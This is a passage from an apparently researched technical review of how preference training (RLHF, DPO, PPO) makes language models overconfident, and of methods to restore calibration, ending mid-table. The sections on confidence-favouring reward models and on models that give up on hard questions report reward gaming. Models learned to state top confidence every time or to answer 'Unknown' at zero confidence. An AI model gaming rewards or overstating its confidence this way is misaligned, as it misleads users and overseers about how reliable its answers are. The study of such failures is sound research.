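Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the base Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is more direct evidence that preference training harms calibration than any comparison of base and chat models, though it comes from one model family. The comparison shows worse calibration when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers, but it doesn't measure resolution separately.

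### What happens to stated confidence at the preference stage

There is less evidence on how preference optimisation affects what models say about their own answers. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) had a model check its answers before and after DPO. The original model flagged 67.8% of its errors. After DPO, one version flagged 44.7% and another 46.3%, even though the training had improved accuracy.

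A user of the newer versions would get fewer warnings about wrong answers. But a yes-or-no flag isn't a probability, and the drop has two possible explanations. The model may have become less likely to flag any answer, right or wrong, which a lower threshold for doubt could partly correct. Or it may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Comparing the share of correct answers that each version flagged would help distinguish the two explanations.

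*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that post-training preserves some of what stated confidence depends on. The researchers found a pattern in base models' internal activity that raises or lowers the confidence they state. Adding the same pattern to the chat versions also changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. This makes it more plausible that post-training distorts how models report their confidence than that it completely removes the underlying signal. However, a pattern that controls how confident a model sounds doesn't necessarily indicate whether its answers are right.

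There is therefore strong evidence that stated confidence loses reliability when models rate fixed claims, but the evidence is mixed when they rate their own answers. Sampling agreement can lose both reliability and resolution, and it loses all resolution on questions where every sample agrees. It is still unclear whether stated confidence loses resolution. None of these studies reports the Brier score of stated confidence, split into reliability and resolution, for the same model immediately before and after preference optimisation.

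## Why would training on preferences make a model overconfident?

In next-word training, a model does best when its probabilities match how often each word actually comes next, whereas in preference optimisation it does best by always giving the answer with the highest reward, even if that answer's lead is small. Simple algebra shows how this difference can make a model overconfident. Experiments point to other causes, such as reward models that give higher scores to answers stating high confidence.

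### Why base models tend to be calibrated

In next-word training, the loss for each token is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so a model can't lower its expected loss by overstating its confidence. If "Jefferson" comes next in 70% of the passages that the model can't distinguish, it minimizes its expected loss by giving "Jefferson" a probability of 70%.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that even an imperfect model should be roughly calibrated. Suppose the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold make up 80% of what it generates but only 70% of real text. The model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of those texts down slightly and the rest up to compensate. The slope of the loss with respect to this scaling equals the gap between the two percentages, here 0.10. A model flexible enough to make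 the adjustment should therefore finish training with a small gap. The argument covers only one threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

This kind of calibration means agreement with the training text, which is sometimes false. A model calibrated this way can also still make errors. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

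### Why a reward for the right answer favours certainty

Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, each with two possible answers, and the first answer is right 70% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is a straight line in p, so the best value is p = 1. The logarithmic score has its best value at 0.7.

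| Probability of the first answer | Expected logarithmic score (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.696 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.70 |

A model that earns a point for each correct answer scores best by always giving the likelier answer. But if that answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a tester who treats p, the model's probability of giving it, as the model's confidence will measure 100% instead of 70%.

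The same thing happens when the reward comes from people's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people prefer one answer to another 51% of the time. An accurate reward model gives the preferred answer a slightly higher reward, so a model trained only to maximise reward will never give the other.

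### What the KL penalty does

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model's distribution over answers, π_ref is the reference model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

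For an answer y with reward r(y), the best distribution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two answers, training therefore multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the first answer's reward is higher by 1. The reference odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.5, training multiplies these odds by e², or about 7.4, so the probabilities become 92% and 8%. The table assumes that the first answer is right 60% of the time, so the reference model is perfectly calibrated.

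| β | Probability of the first answer | Accuracy of the likelier answer | Reliability term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 0.041 | 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 60% | 0.101 | 0.341 |
| 0.1 | more than 99.99% | 60% | 0.160 | 0.400 |

The first answer is the more likely one in every row, so a benchmark that scores the model's most likely answer would show no loss of accuracy. If the tester sampled answers instead, accuracy would rise from 52% for the reference model, which sometimes gives the less likely answer, to 60% for the β = 0.1 model.

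The example assumes that the first answer gets a higher reward whether or not it is right. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't remove the problem when the model can't tell the questions apart. The expected rewards are then 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the first answer again rises to 92%. Training that teaches the model to tell the questions apart could improve both accuracy and resolution.

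Even a perfect reward model would leave the trained model overconfident. In the standard model of preferences, if people split 60–40 between two answers, the reward gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the reference model also splits 60–40, the trained model gives the more popular answer a probability of 69% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. Even at β = 1, the same preference in effect counts twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward. Xiao and colleagues show that the two sources combine in this way, and that replacing KL with other penalties of the same family doesn't remove the distortion. Stopping training early can reduce it, but doesn't change the optimum.

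### DPO and pairs labelled once

For each pair of answers, one preferred (y_w) and one rejected (y_l), DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(βm)

m = ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The margin m measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer.

This loss is a logarithmic score for a forecast of which answer people will prefer. If ten people compared the pair and seven chose the first answer, the loss would be lowest when σ(βm) = 0.7. But if a dataset contains each pair only once, with one label, the observed preference is 100%, so the loss for that pair keeps falling as m grows and never reaches a minimum.

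Huang and colleagues state this as a theorem. The slope of the loss with respect to m is −βσ(−βm), which is negative for every finite m. The slope shrinks quickly, though, and at βm = 5 it is about 75 times smaller than at the start of training. A single pass through the data may therefore produce only a modest margin, while repeated passes keep increasing it.

DPO's KL penalty can't stop this, because a single label implies an infinite reward gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives this as one reason for developing IPO, an alternative to DPO whose loss is lowest at a finite margin. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, with the related point that removing the reward model also removes a useful restraint on training.

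DPO can sharpen a model greatly even when several people label each pair of answers. If seven out of ten people prefer the first answer, the margin that minimizes the loss at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the first answer over the second by about 4,800. A 60–40 split in the reference model would become more than 99.9% to less than 0.1%.

However, a growing margin doesn't have to make the model more confident in the preferred answer. The margin also grows if both answers become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Cal-DPO* when they trained Zephyr's SFT checkpoint with DPO. The margin kept increasing while the preferred answers became less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability must have gone to answers outside the pair. Huang and colleagues' algebra therefore doesn't establish their conclusion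 that DPO drives the model towards certainty in its top answer.

Their ten-pass experiment, described earlier, gives the idea some support. As calibration worsened, the gap between the scores of the model's two most likely tokens grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth. In a second run, they capped the DPO margin, which kept the gap between 3.60 and 3.78. ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, although accuracy stayed at about 47.6%. ECE rose less than in ordinary DPO, so growing margins probably contribute to overconfidence, but they can't fully explain it.

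### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. If the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, the trained model will too, even if the reward model rates the answers equally. When the researchers sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability.

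Three of the same researchers applied the idea to calibration in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that after RLHF or DPO, the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one exceeds the share of people who prefer it, and that this excess carries over to pairs outside the training data. On a multiple-choice question, the model then puts nearly all its probability on one of the letters A to D, whether or not it is correct.

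The extension to multiple choice is a hypothesis, since the formulas apply to the answers that training rewarded and don't cover the letter "B" on a medical exam. It fits the large rises in ECE on multiple-choice tests after post-training. Other findings also suggest a general narrowing. For example, Proskurina and colleagues found that models' different explanations for an answer became more alike after instruction tuning, even when controlling for length and for which answer the model chose. But these comparisons used base and finished chat models, so SFT could have caused some or all of the narrowing.

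### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

The explanations so far concern the probabilities of answers, but a reward model can also favour stated confidence directly, because it is part of the text. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to about 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. High confidence scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3.

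The table shows how often each reward model scored one version higher than the other, excluding ties. The third model is a chat model trained with DPO, and its probabilities can also be used as rewards.

| Reward model | Better answer favoured, no confidence shown | High confidence favoured, same better answer | High confidence favoured, same worse answer | Worse answer with high confidence favoured over better answer with low |
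|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

A calibrated reward model would score a bad answer higher when it is given with low confidence. All three models usually scored high confidence higher, and the confidence line was enough to reverse most of ArmoRM's judgements. The effect was much weaker in the DPO model.

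One reason for caution is that the prompt asked for confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response, so a reward model might treat a low confidence score as a sign of a poor answer. Leng and colleagues also note that the data used to train reward models rarely contains confidence scores, so the test inputs differed from most of that data.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method often used for RLHF. They report that calibration was worse after ordinary PPO than after SFT, but their results are mixed. Across six tests, two models and two styles of prompt, ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13.

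PPO made the models slightly more confident, but accuracy also improved in 21 of the 24 comparisons, which often hid the effect. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum rose in all 24 comparisons, by about one percentage point on average. When Llama reasoned through school mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, but the implied average confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%.

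A second version of PPO tested the cause more directly. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the ordinary reward model could reward high scores. When Llama then answered test questions without reasoning, its implied average confidence was 99–100% on all six tests, up from 87–99% after SFT, so it had in effect learned to give a score of 10 out of 10 every time. AUROC fell from 0.52–0.61 to 0.50–0.52. The effect on Mistral was smaller and less consistent.

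### Tests that punish "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how benchmarks are scored. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know", as long as some of its guesses are right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

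*Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates this behaviour with a question to DeepSeek-V3, which was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differing answers showed that it was uncertain, but a person who asked once would have seen only a definite date.

The claim about scoring follows from arithmetic. It is less certain that the claim explains how models behave, because that depends on developers training or selecting models to do well on such benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this, but don't test what happens to a model when the scoring changes. Their argument is also a better explanation of why a model answers when it could abstain than of why its stated confidence is too high, since a model could guess every time and still report accurately that each guess has a 20% chance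 of being right.

### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

The 18-point gap in stated confidence between answers presented as the model's own and as the user's also appears with other measures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an average gap of 16 points with P(True) and 27 points when models chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 points with P(True), 11 with percentages and 22 with phrases.

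Models also gave implausibly high confidence to several competing answers. The confidences in a question's four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their total averaged between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also list sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, among the causes of poor calibration after RLHF. Sycophancy would have raised confidence in the user's answers in this experiment, so if it was present, the opposite effect outweighed it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

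The experiment shows that the effect exists in these chat models, but not that preference optimisation created it. SFT also trains models on conversations with separate user and assistant roles, so the effect could have started there.

### Reliability or resolution?

All but one of these explanations predict a worse reliability term. Their predictions for resolution differ, and resolution determines how much relabelling can repair.

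| Explanation | Support | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, limited by a KL penalty | Derived | Worse | Kept in token probabilities if the reward gap is constant, but reduced in sampling agreement |
| Unlimited DPO margins | Derived for each pair, with some experimental support for the effect on confidence | Worse with more training | No firm prediction |
| Preference collapse in multiple choice | Hypothesis that fits the observed overconfidence | Worse | No firm prediction |
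| Reward models that favour stated confidence | Shown by experiment | Worse for stated confidence | Lost if every answer gets the top score |
| Tests that punish "I don't know" | Derived for the scoring, not tested in training | No direct effect | No direct effect, but fewer refusals |
| Higher confidence in own answers | Shown by experiment, but the training stage is unknown | Worse | May fall |

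To see why the source of confidence matters, suppose a reference model gives 60% confidence to half its answers and 80% to the rest, and is right 60% and 80% of the time. Training with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5 raises the two levels to 92% and 97%. Relabelling can turn them back into 60% and 80%, so only the reliability term gets worse. At β = 0.1, both levels exceed 99.99%. The exact token probabilities still differ, but ten sampled answers would almost always agree in both groups. Confidence measured by sampling agreement would therefore lose nearly all its resolution.

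Token probabilities can also lose resolution if the reward gap varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as style. If the gap at β = 0.5 were 0.49 for the 60% group and 0 for the 80% group, training would leave both at 80%, and no relabelling could separate them.

Huang and colleagues' results fit the prediction for sampling. They used how widely sampled answers differed in meaning to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for chat models. Token probabilities, as noted earlier, still did better than chance on the most confident answers of two chat models. These chat models had also been through SFT, so the results don't show how much resolution preference optimisation alone removed.

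## Can lost calibration be restored without losing accuracy?

Researchers have restored much of the lost calibration in small open models, often without lowering accuracy. Temperature scaling changes only the model's confidences, so it can improve reliability but can't restore lost resolution. Merging and further training change the model's weights, which can improve both resolution and accuracy but can also undo some of what alignment achieved.

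### Temperature scaling

A language model computes a score called a logit for each possible token, then converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, T, before this conversion. For a yes-or-no claim with confidence p, this raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to the power 1/T. An overconfident model usually needs a T above 1, which moves every confidence towards 50%.

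A developer chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score or the lowest ECE on a set of questions with known answers. Changing T doesn't change which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same.

Scaling also keeps the confidences in yes-or-no claims in the same order and never makes two different confidences equal, so resolution stays the same.

Even the reliability term may improve only partly, because a single T can't correct every confidence level. Model D, from the earlier comparison, gives 99% to answers that are right 90% of the time and 80% to answers that are right 30% of the time. The T with the best Brier score is about 3.7, which turns 99% into 78% and 80% into 59%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.279 to 0.20, whereas replacing each confidence level with its actual accuracy would lower it to 0.15. Scaling can't bring the 80% group down to 30%, because no T can move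 a confidence from above 50% to below it.

With more than two options, the order of the model's top confidences across questions can change slightly. Suppose a model gives the options 50%, 48%, 1% and 1% on one question, and 55%, 15%, 15% and 15% on another. At T = 2, its top confidences become 44% and 39%, so the first answer now ranks above the second. These changes may raise or lower resolution a little.

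A temperature T chosen on one kind of question may not suit another. Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right on 70% of trivia questions and 90% of school science questions. A temperature chosen on trivia lowers its confidence to 70% on both, which leaves it 20 points underconfident on science.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fitted T for four chat models on questions from MMLU and two other multiple-choice sets. On new questions from the same sets, temperature scaling cut ECE by 42% to 60%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used for fitting, it cut ECE by 74% for Vicuna-7B but by only 12% for OLMo 2 7B.

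Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, report worse results for Qwen3-4B. After training on MMLU, temperature scaling raised the model's ECE on four of five other datasets. But they sampled answers when they used scaling and took the most likely answer when they didn't, so accuracy changed too, and the rise in ECE may not be due to scaling alone.

### Merging the model with its base version

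Hu and colleagues tried to repair chat models by averaging their weights with those of their base versions:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × chat weights

At λ = 0 the result is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the chat model. The main results come from a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the plain average gave similar results. Merging needs no training, labelled questions or GPU. A merged model can answer differently from both the base and chat models, so merging can change accuracy and resolution as well as reliability.

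The table shows results for two models on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

| Model | λ | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 (base) | 31.5% | 0.058 | 7.8% |
| | 0.7 | 33.0% | 0.065 | 28.8% |
| | 0.9 | 32.4% | 0.080 | 39.2% |
| | 1 (chat) | 29.1% | 0.320 | 73.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 (base) | 34.7% | 0.046 | 19.4% |
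| | 0.5 | 35.2% | 0.272 | 47.5% |
| | 0.9 | 33.1% | 0.471 | 76.2% |
| | 1 (chat) | 33.6% | 0.597 | 77.1% |

At λ = 0.7, the merged Llama model was more accurate than either parent and almost as well calibrated as the base model. But it was much worse than the chat model at following instructions, which is a serious drawback in a model meant for conversation. Gemma at λ = 0.9 kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions but recovered little calibration.

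The gains in accuracy on GPQA are uncertain, because the test has only about 550 distinct questions and 33.0% is the best score among nine merges tested on those same questions. The evidence is stronger on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. The Gemma-3-12B merge at λ = 0.4 scored 44.3%, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the chat model. Its ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.53 for the chat model. The improvements in ECE on both tests are too large to be due to chance.

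Merging can also weaken safety training. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores mean a safer model, the Gemma chat model scored 86 and the base model 43. The merge at λ = 0.9 scored 58, and merges with λ of 0.5 or less scored no better than the base model. Hu and colleagues write that no merged model was less safe than its base version, but in their own figures for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model scored 60.3 and every merge scored slightly lower, between 57.8 and 59.3.

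Hu and colleagues merged only base and chat models, so their method undoes some of the SFT as well as some of the preference optimisation. A developer with the SFT checkpoint could merge that with the preference-optimised model instead, which might preserve more of the model's ability to follow instructions. They also report no Brier scores or AUROC, so it is unclear whether merging restores resolution.

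### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* further trained four chat models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The loss was the logarithmic score of the probability the model gave to the correct letter. This score is strictly proper, so the training favors probabilities that match the true ones, much as next-word training does.

The researchers call this calibration-aware fine-tuning, and the table compares it with temperature scaling. The ECE columns list values for the original chat model, the temperature-scaled model and the fine-tuned model, in that order. The accuracy columns omit temperature scaling because it doesn't affect accuracy.

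| Model | ECE, same question sets | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, same question sets | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 | 62.3%, 64.1% | 78.1%, 80.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 | 43.4%, 44.8% | 52.3%, 61.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 | 62.1%, 66.1% | 66.4%, 70.9% |
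| Mistral-7B | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 | 63.3%, 65.1% | 75.7%, 78.6% |

Fine-tuning lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20% to 2–7% on the question sets used for fine-tuning, and accuracy rose in every case. On ARC-Challenge, it did much better than temperature scaling for OLMo and Mistral, but slightly worse for the other two models.

The training did little harm to the models' general answers. When GPT-4 compared answers from the fine-tuned and original versions, it preferred the fine-tuned version between 46% and 62% of the time. The researchers didn't test refusals or other safety behaviour. They measured calibration only on option letters, so the method may not help when a model writes its own answer.

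### Is there an accuracy above which calibration is impossible?

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* also claims that a model can become too accurate to be perfectly calibrated. It defines critical accuracy as the highest accuracy that a model with an ECE of zero can reach. A more accurate model can't have an ECE of zero by definition, so the open question is whether the critical accuracy is below 100%.

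If developers can relabel a model's confidences, they can bring its ECE to zero without changing any answers by replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy. Model C is the result of doing this to a model that is right 60% of the time, and the same method works for one that is right 90% of the time. In the 90% case, developers can also set the option probabilities this way, giving 90% to the chosen letter and splitting the remaining 10% among the others.

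The paper's theorems don't rule out restoring calibration without losing accuracy. They assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities, including one that gives 100% to the correct option every time. Such a model would have perfect accuracy and an ECE of zero. The theorems also set a lower limit on the distance between a model's probabilities and those of an ideal model, but that distance can be large even when ECE is zero.

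The paper's experiments offer little support even for the weaker claim that a particular network and training method can't easily achieve both high accuracy and good calibration, though that claim could still be true. In a second version of the fine-tuning, the models also learned to predict the text of the questions. The Tulu 3 model's accuracy on the same question sets then rose to 90%, with an ECE of 0.088. Adding a penalty for calibration error lowered its accuracy to 83% and left ECE almost unchanged at 0.090. For Mistral-7B, the penalty lowered accuracy from 91% to 83% and didn't improve ECE either. For Vicuna-7B, it improved ECE from 0.122 to 0.047 but lowered accuracy from 83% to 60%.

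These results suggest that the penalty was a poor training target. When the researchers trained on the penalty alone, all four models reached an ECE close to zero, but their accuracy was about 25%, no better than guessing. That outcome would have a worse Brier score than an accurate, calibrated model. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875, while a model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, where lower is better.

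### Adding a calibration term to DPO

A developer could also try to prevent the loss of calibration during preference optimisation. In the ten-pass experiment described earlier, Huang and colleagues capped the DPO margin, which slowed the rise in ECE but didn't stop it.

Parikh and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss that compares the model's confidence in each token with an estimate of whether the token is correct. On five datasets, this lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE by 2 to 8 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO. Accuracy changed by −1.3 to +3.2 points.

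Most of the calibration error remained, with an ECE between 0.15 and 0.26. DPO had not caused most of this error, since the SFT checkpoint's ECE was within 2 points of the DPO version's on four of the five datasets and higher on the fifth.

The added term also has a theoretical weakness. It uses the absolute gap between confidence and correctness, which rewards exaggerated confidence, as shown earlier. Parikh and colleagues chose this gap because its average is never smaller than ECE, but the squared gap would have avoided the problem.

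### The Brier score as a reward

Damani and colleagues proposed training directly on the Brier score in 2025. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states its confidence in that answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, write the reward as

reward = z − (q − z)²

where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

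Suppose an answer has a chance s of being correct. The expected value of z is s, and the expected squared error is (q − s)² + s(1 − s), as shown earlier. The expected reward is therefore

s − (q − s)² − s(1 − s) = s² − (q − s)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals s, the probability that its answer is correct. That reward is then s², which grows with s, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Accuracy and calibration therefore don't conflict, at least for a model that has found the best strategy.

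This depends on the balance between the two parts of the reward. If the squared error has weight k, an honest model's expected reward is s − ks(1 − s). This never falls as s rises if k is at most 1, but for larger k it falls at first. The table shows an honest model's expected reward under four reward functions.

| Chance of being correct | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | Squared error alone, as a penalty |
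|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the reward gives equal weight to correctness and a logarithmic penalty on stated confidence, a model's expected reward for a best answer with a 50% chance of being right is −0.19. The model could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Its best answer has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above about 65%. If the penalty is twice the squared error, this threshold is 50%. If the reward is the squared-error penalty alone, with no credit for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer scores as well as one that is certain to be right, and better than any uncertain answer.

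### What RLCR does to accuracy and calibration

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared RLCR with reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness. They trained three models on mathematics problems, then tested them on six mathematics sets and six sets of other questions, such as trivia and graduate-level science. Each cell gives the result for correctness-only training first, then RLCR, except in the last column, which gives the score of a constant forecast equal to the RLCR model's accuracy.

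| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9%, 54.8% | 0.41, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.58 | 0.25 |
| | Other | 47.6%, 46.0% | 0.50, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6%, 66.0% | 0.31, 0.17 | 0.66, 0.76 | 0.22 |
| | Other | 47.2%, 51.0% | 0.47, 0.26 | 0.55, 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Mathematics | 59.5%, 52.1% | 0.36, 0.29 | 0.51, 0.80 | 0.25 |
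| | Other | 40.5%, 42.1% | 0.53, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.24 |

RLCR greatly improved the Brier score in every row, but from a very bad starting point. Of the three models, only Qwen3-8B clearly beat the constant forecast, and only on mathematics.

RLCR's effect on accuracy varied. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 7 points for Llama-8B and 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. It barely fell for Qwen3-8B, which did better on other questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics from 64.2% to 65.3% and lowered its Brier score from 0.31 to 0.14.

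Part of the accuracy loss may come from the rewards the model receives before it reaches the best strategy. For a fixed stated confidence q and a chance s of answering correctly, the expected reward is 2qs − q². Raising s by 10 percentage points therefore adds 0.18 to the expected reward if the model states 90% confidence, but only 0.02 if it states 10%. Under correctness-only training, the same improvement adds 0.10 whatever confidence the model states. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard questions therefore receives less reward for getting better at them.

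Developers can avoid any loss of accuracy by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate estimator to predict whether its answers are correct. Lee and Lee tested this method. On mathematics, it matched or slightly beat RLCR on the Brier score, with 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.16 for Qwen3-8B, and its AUROC was higher than RLCR's, at 0.72 and 0.83. It did worse than RLCR on the other questions, with Brier scores of 0.31 and 0.28.

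Lee and Lee propose RL-ARC, in which the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It recovered most of Qwen2.5-7B's lost accuracy on mathematics, reaching 56.5%, and had slightly better Brier scores than RLCR in all six rows. However, its reward is no longer proper. It penalises any gap between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being correct would do best by stating 40% confidence in its answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the reward favouring lower confidence, which helps a model that is usually overconfident.

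Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to models that give several answers to a question, each with a confidence. This could restore some of the variety that training removes. Compared with ordinary RLCR, it raised the accuracy of the first answer from 27% to 48% on programming problems but lowered it from 55% to 43% on medical diagnosis.

### Models that give up on hard questions

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit badly balanced rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the passages needed to answer them. The table shows the model's accuracy on that dataset.

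| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone, as a penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The balanced reward hardly affected accuracy. Doubling the squared error in the reward reduced the number of correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as expected from the algebra if the model doesn't try to answer questions it is unlikely to get right. Late in training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

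Exploitation also depended on the dataset. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, doubling the squared error reduced accuracy from 39–53% to almost zero. The same change had almost no effect on Big-Math, another mathematics set, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. A reward that seems harmless on one dataset may therefore fail badly on another.

Tan and colleagues give two general conditions for a safe reward. The model must earn the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, and that expected reward must never fall as the chance rises. A logarithmic penalty can nearly meet both conditions if its weight is small enough. With a weight of about 0.19, the second condition fails only for confidences below 0.5%, and the model's accuracy on every dataset was close to that of a model trained only for correctness.

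### When the Brier score improves but the ranking gets worse

Reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidences that a model states during training. Wang and colleagues found that, before this training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. They prove that the update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B still did not lower its confidence enough on hard problems. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one mathematics set than on another, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

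Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were correct and its own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). For example, if 60% of the answers were correct, the target was 80% for the correct answers and 30% for the wrong ones. They used the same number of training examples for each target value so that training covered the whole range.

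The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B on eight sets of general questions, after training on mathematics.

| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.4% | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
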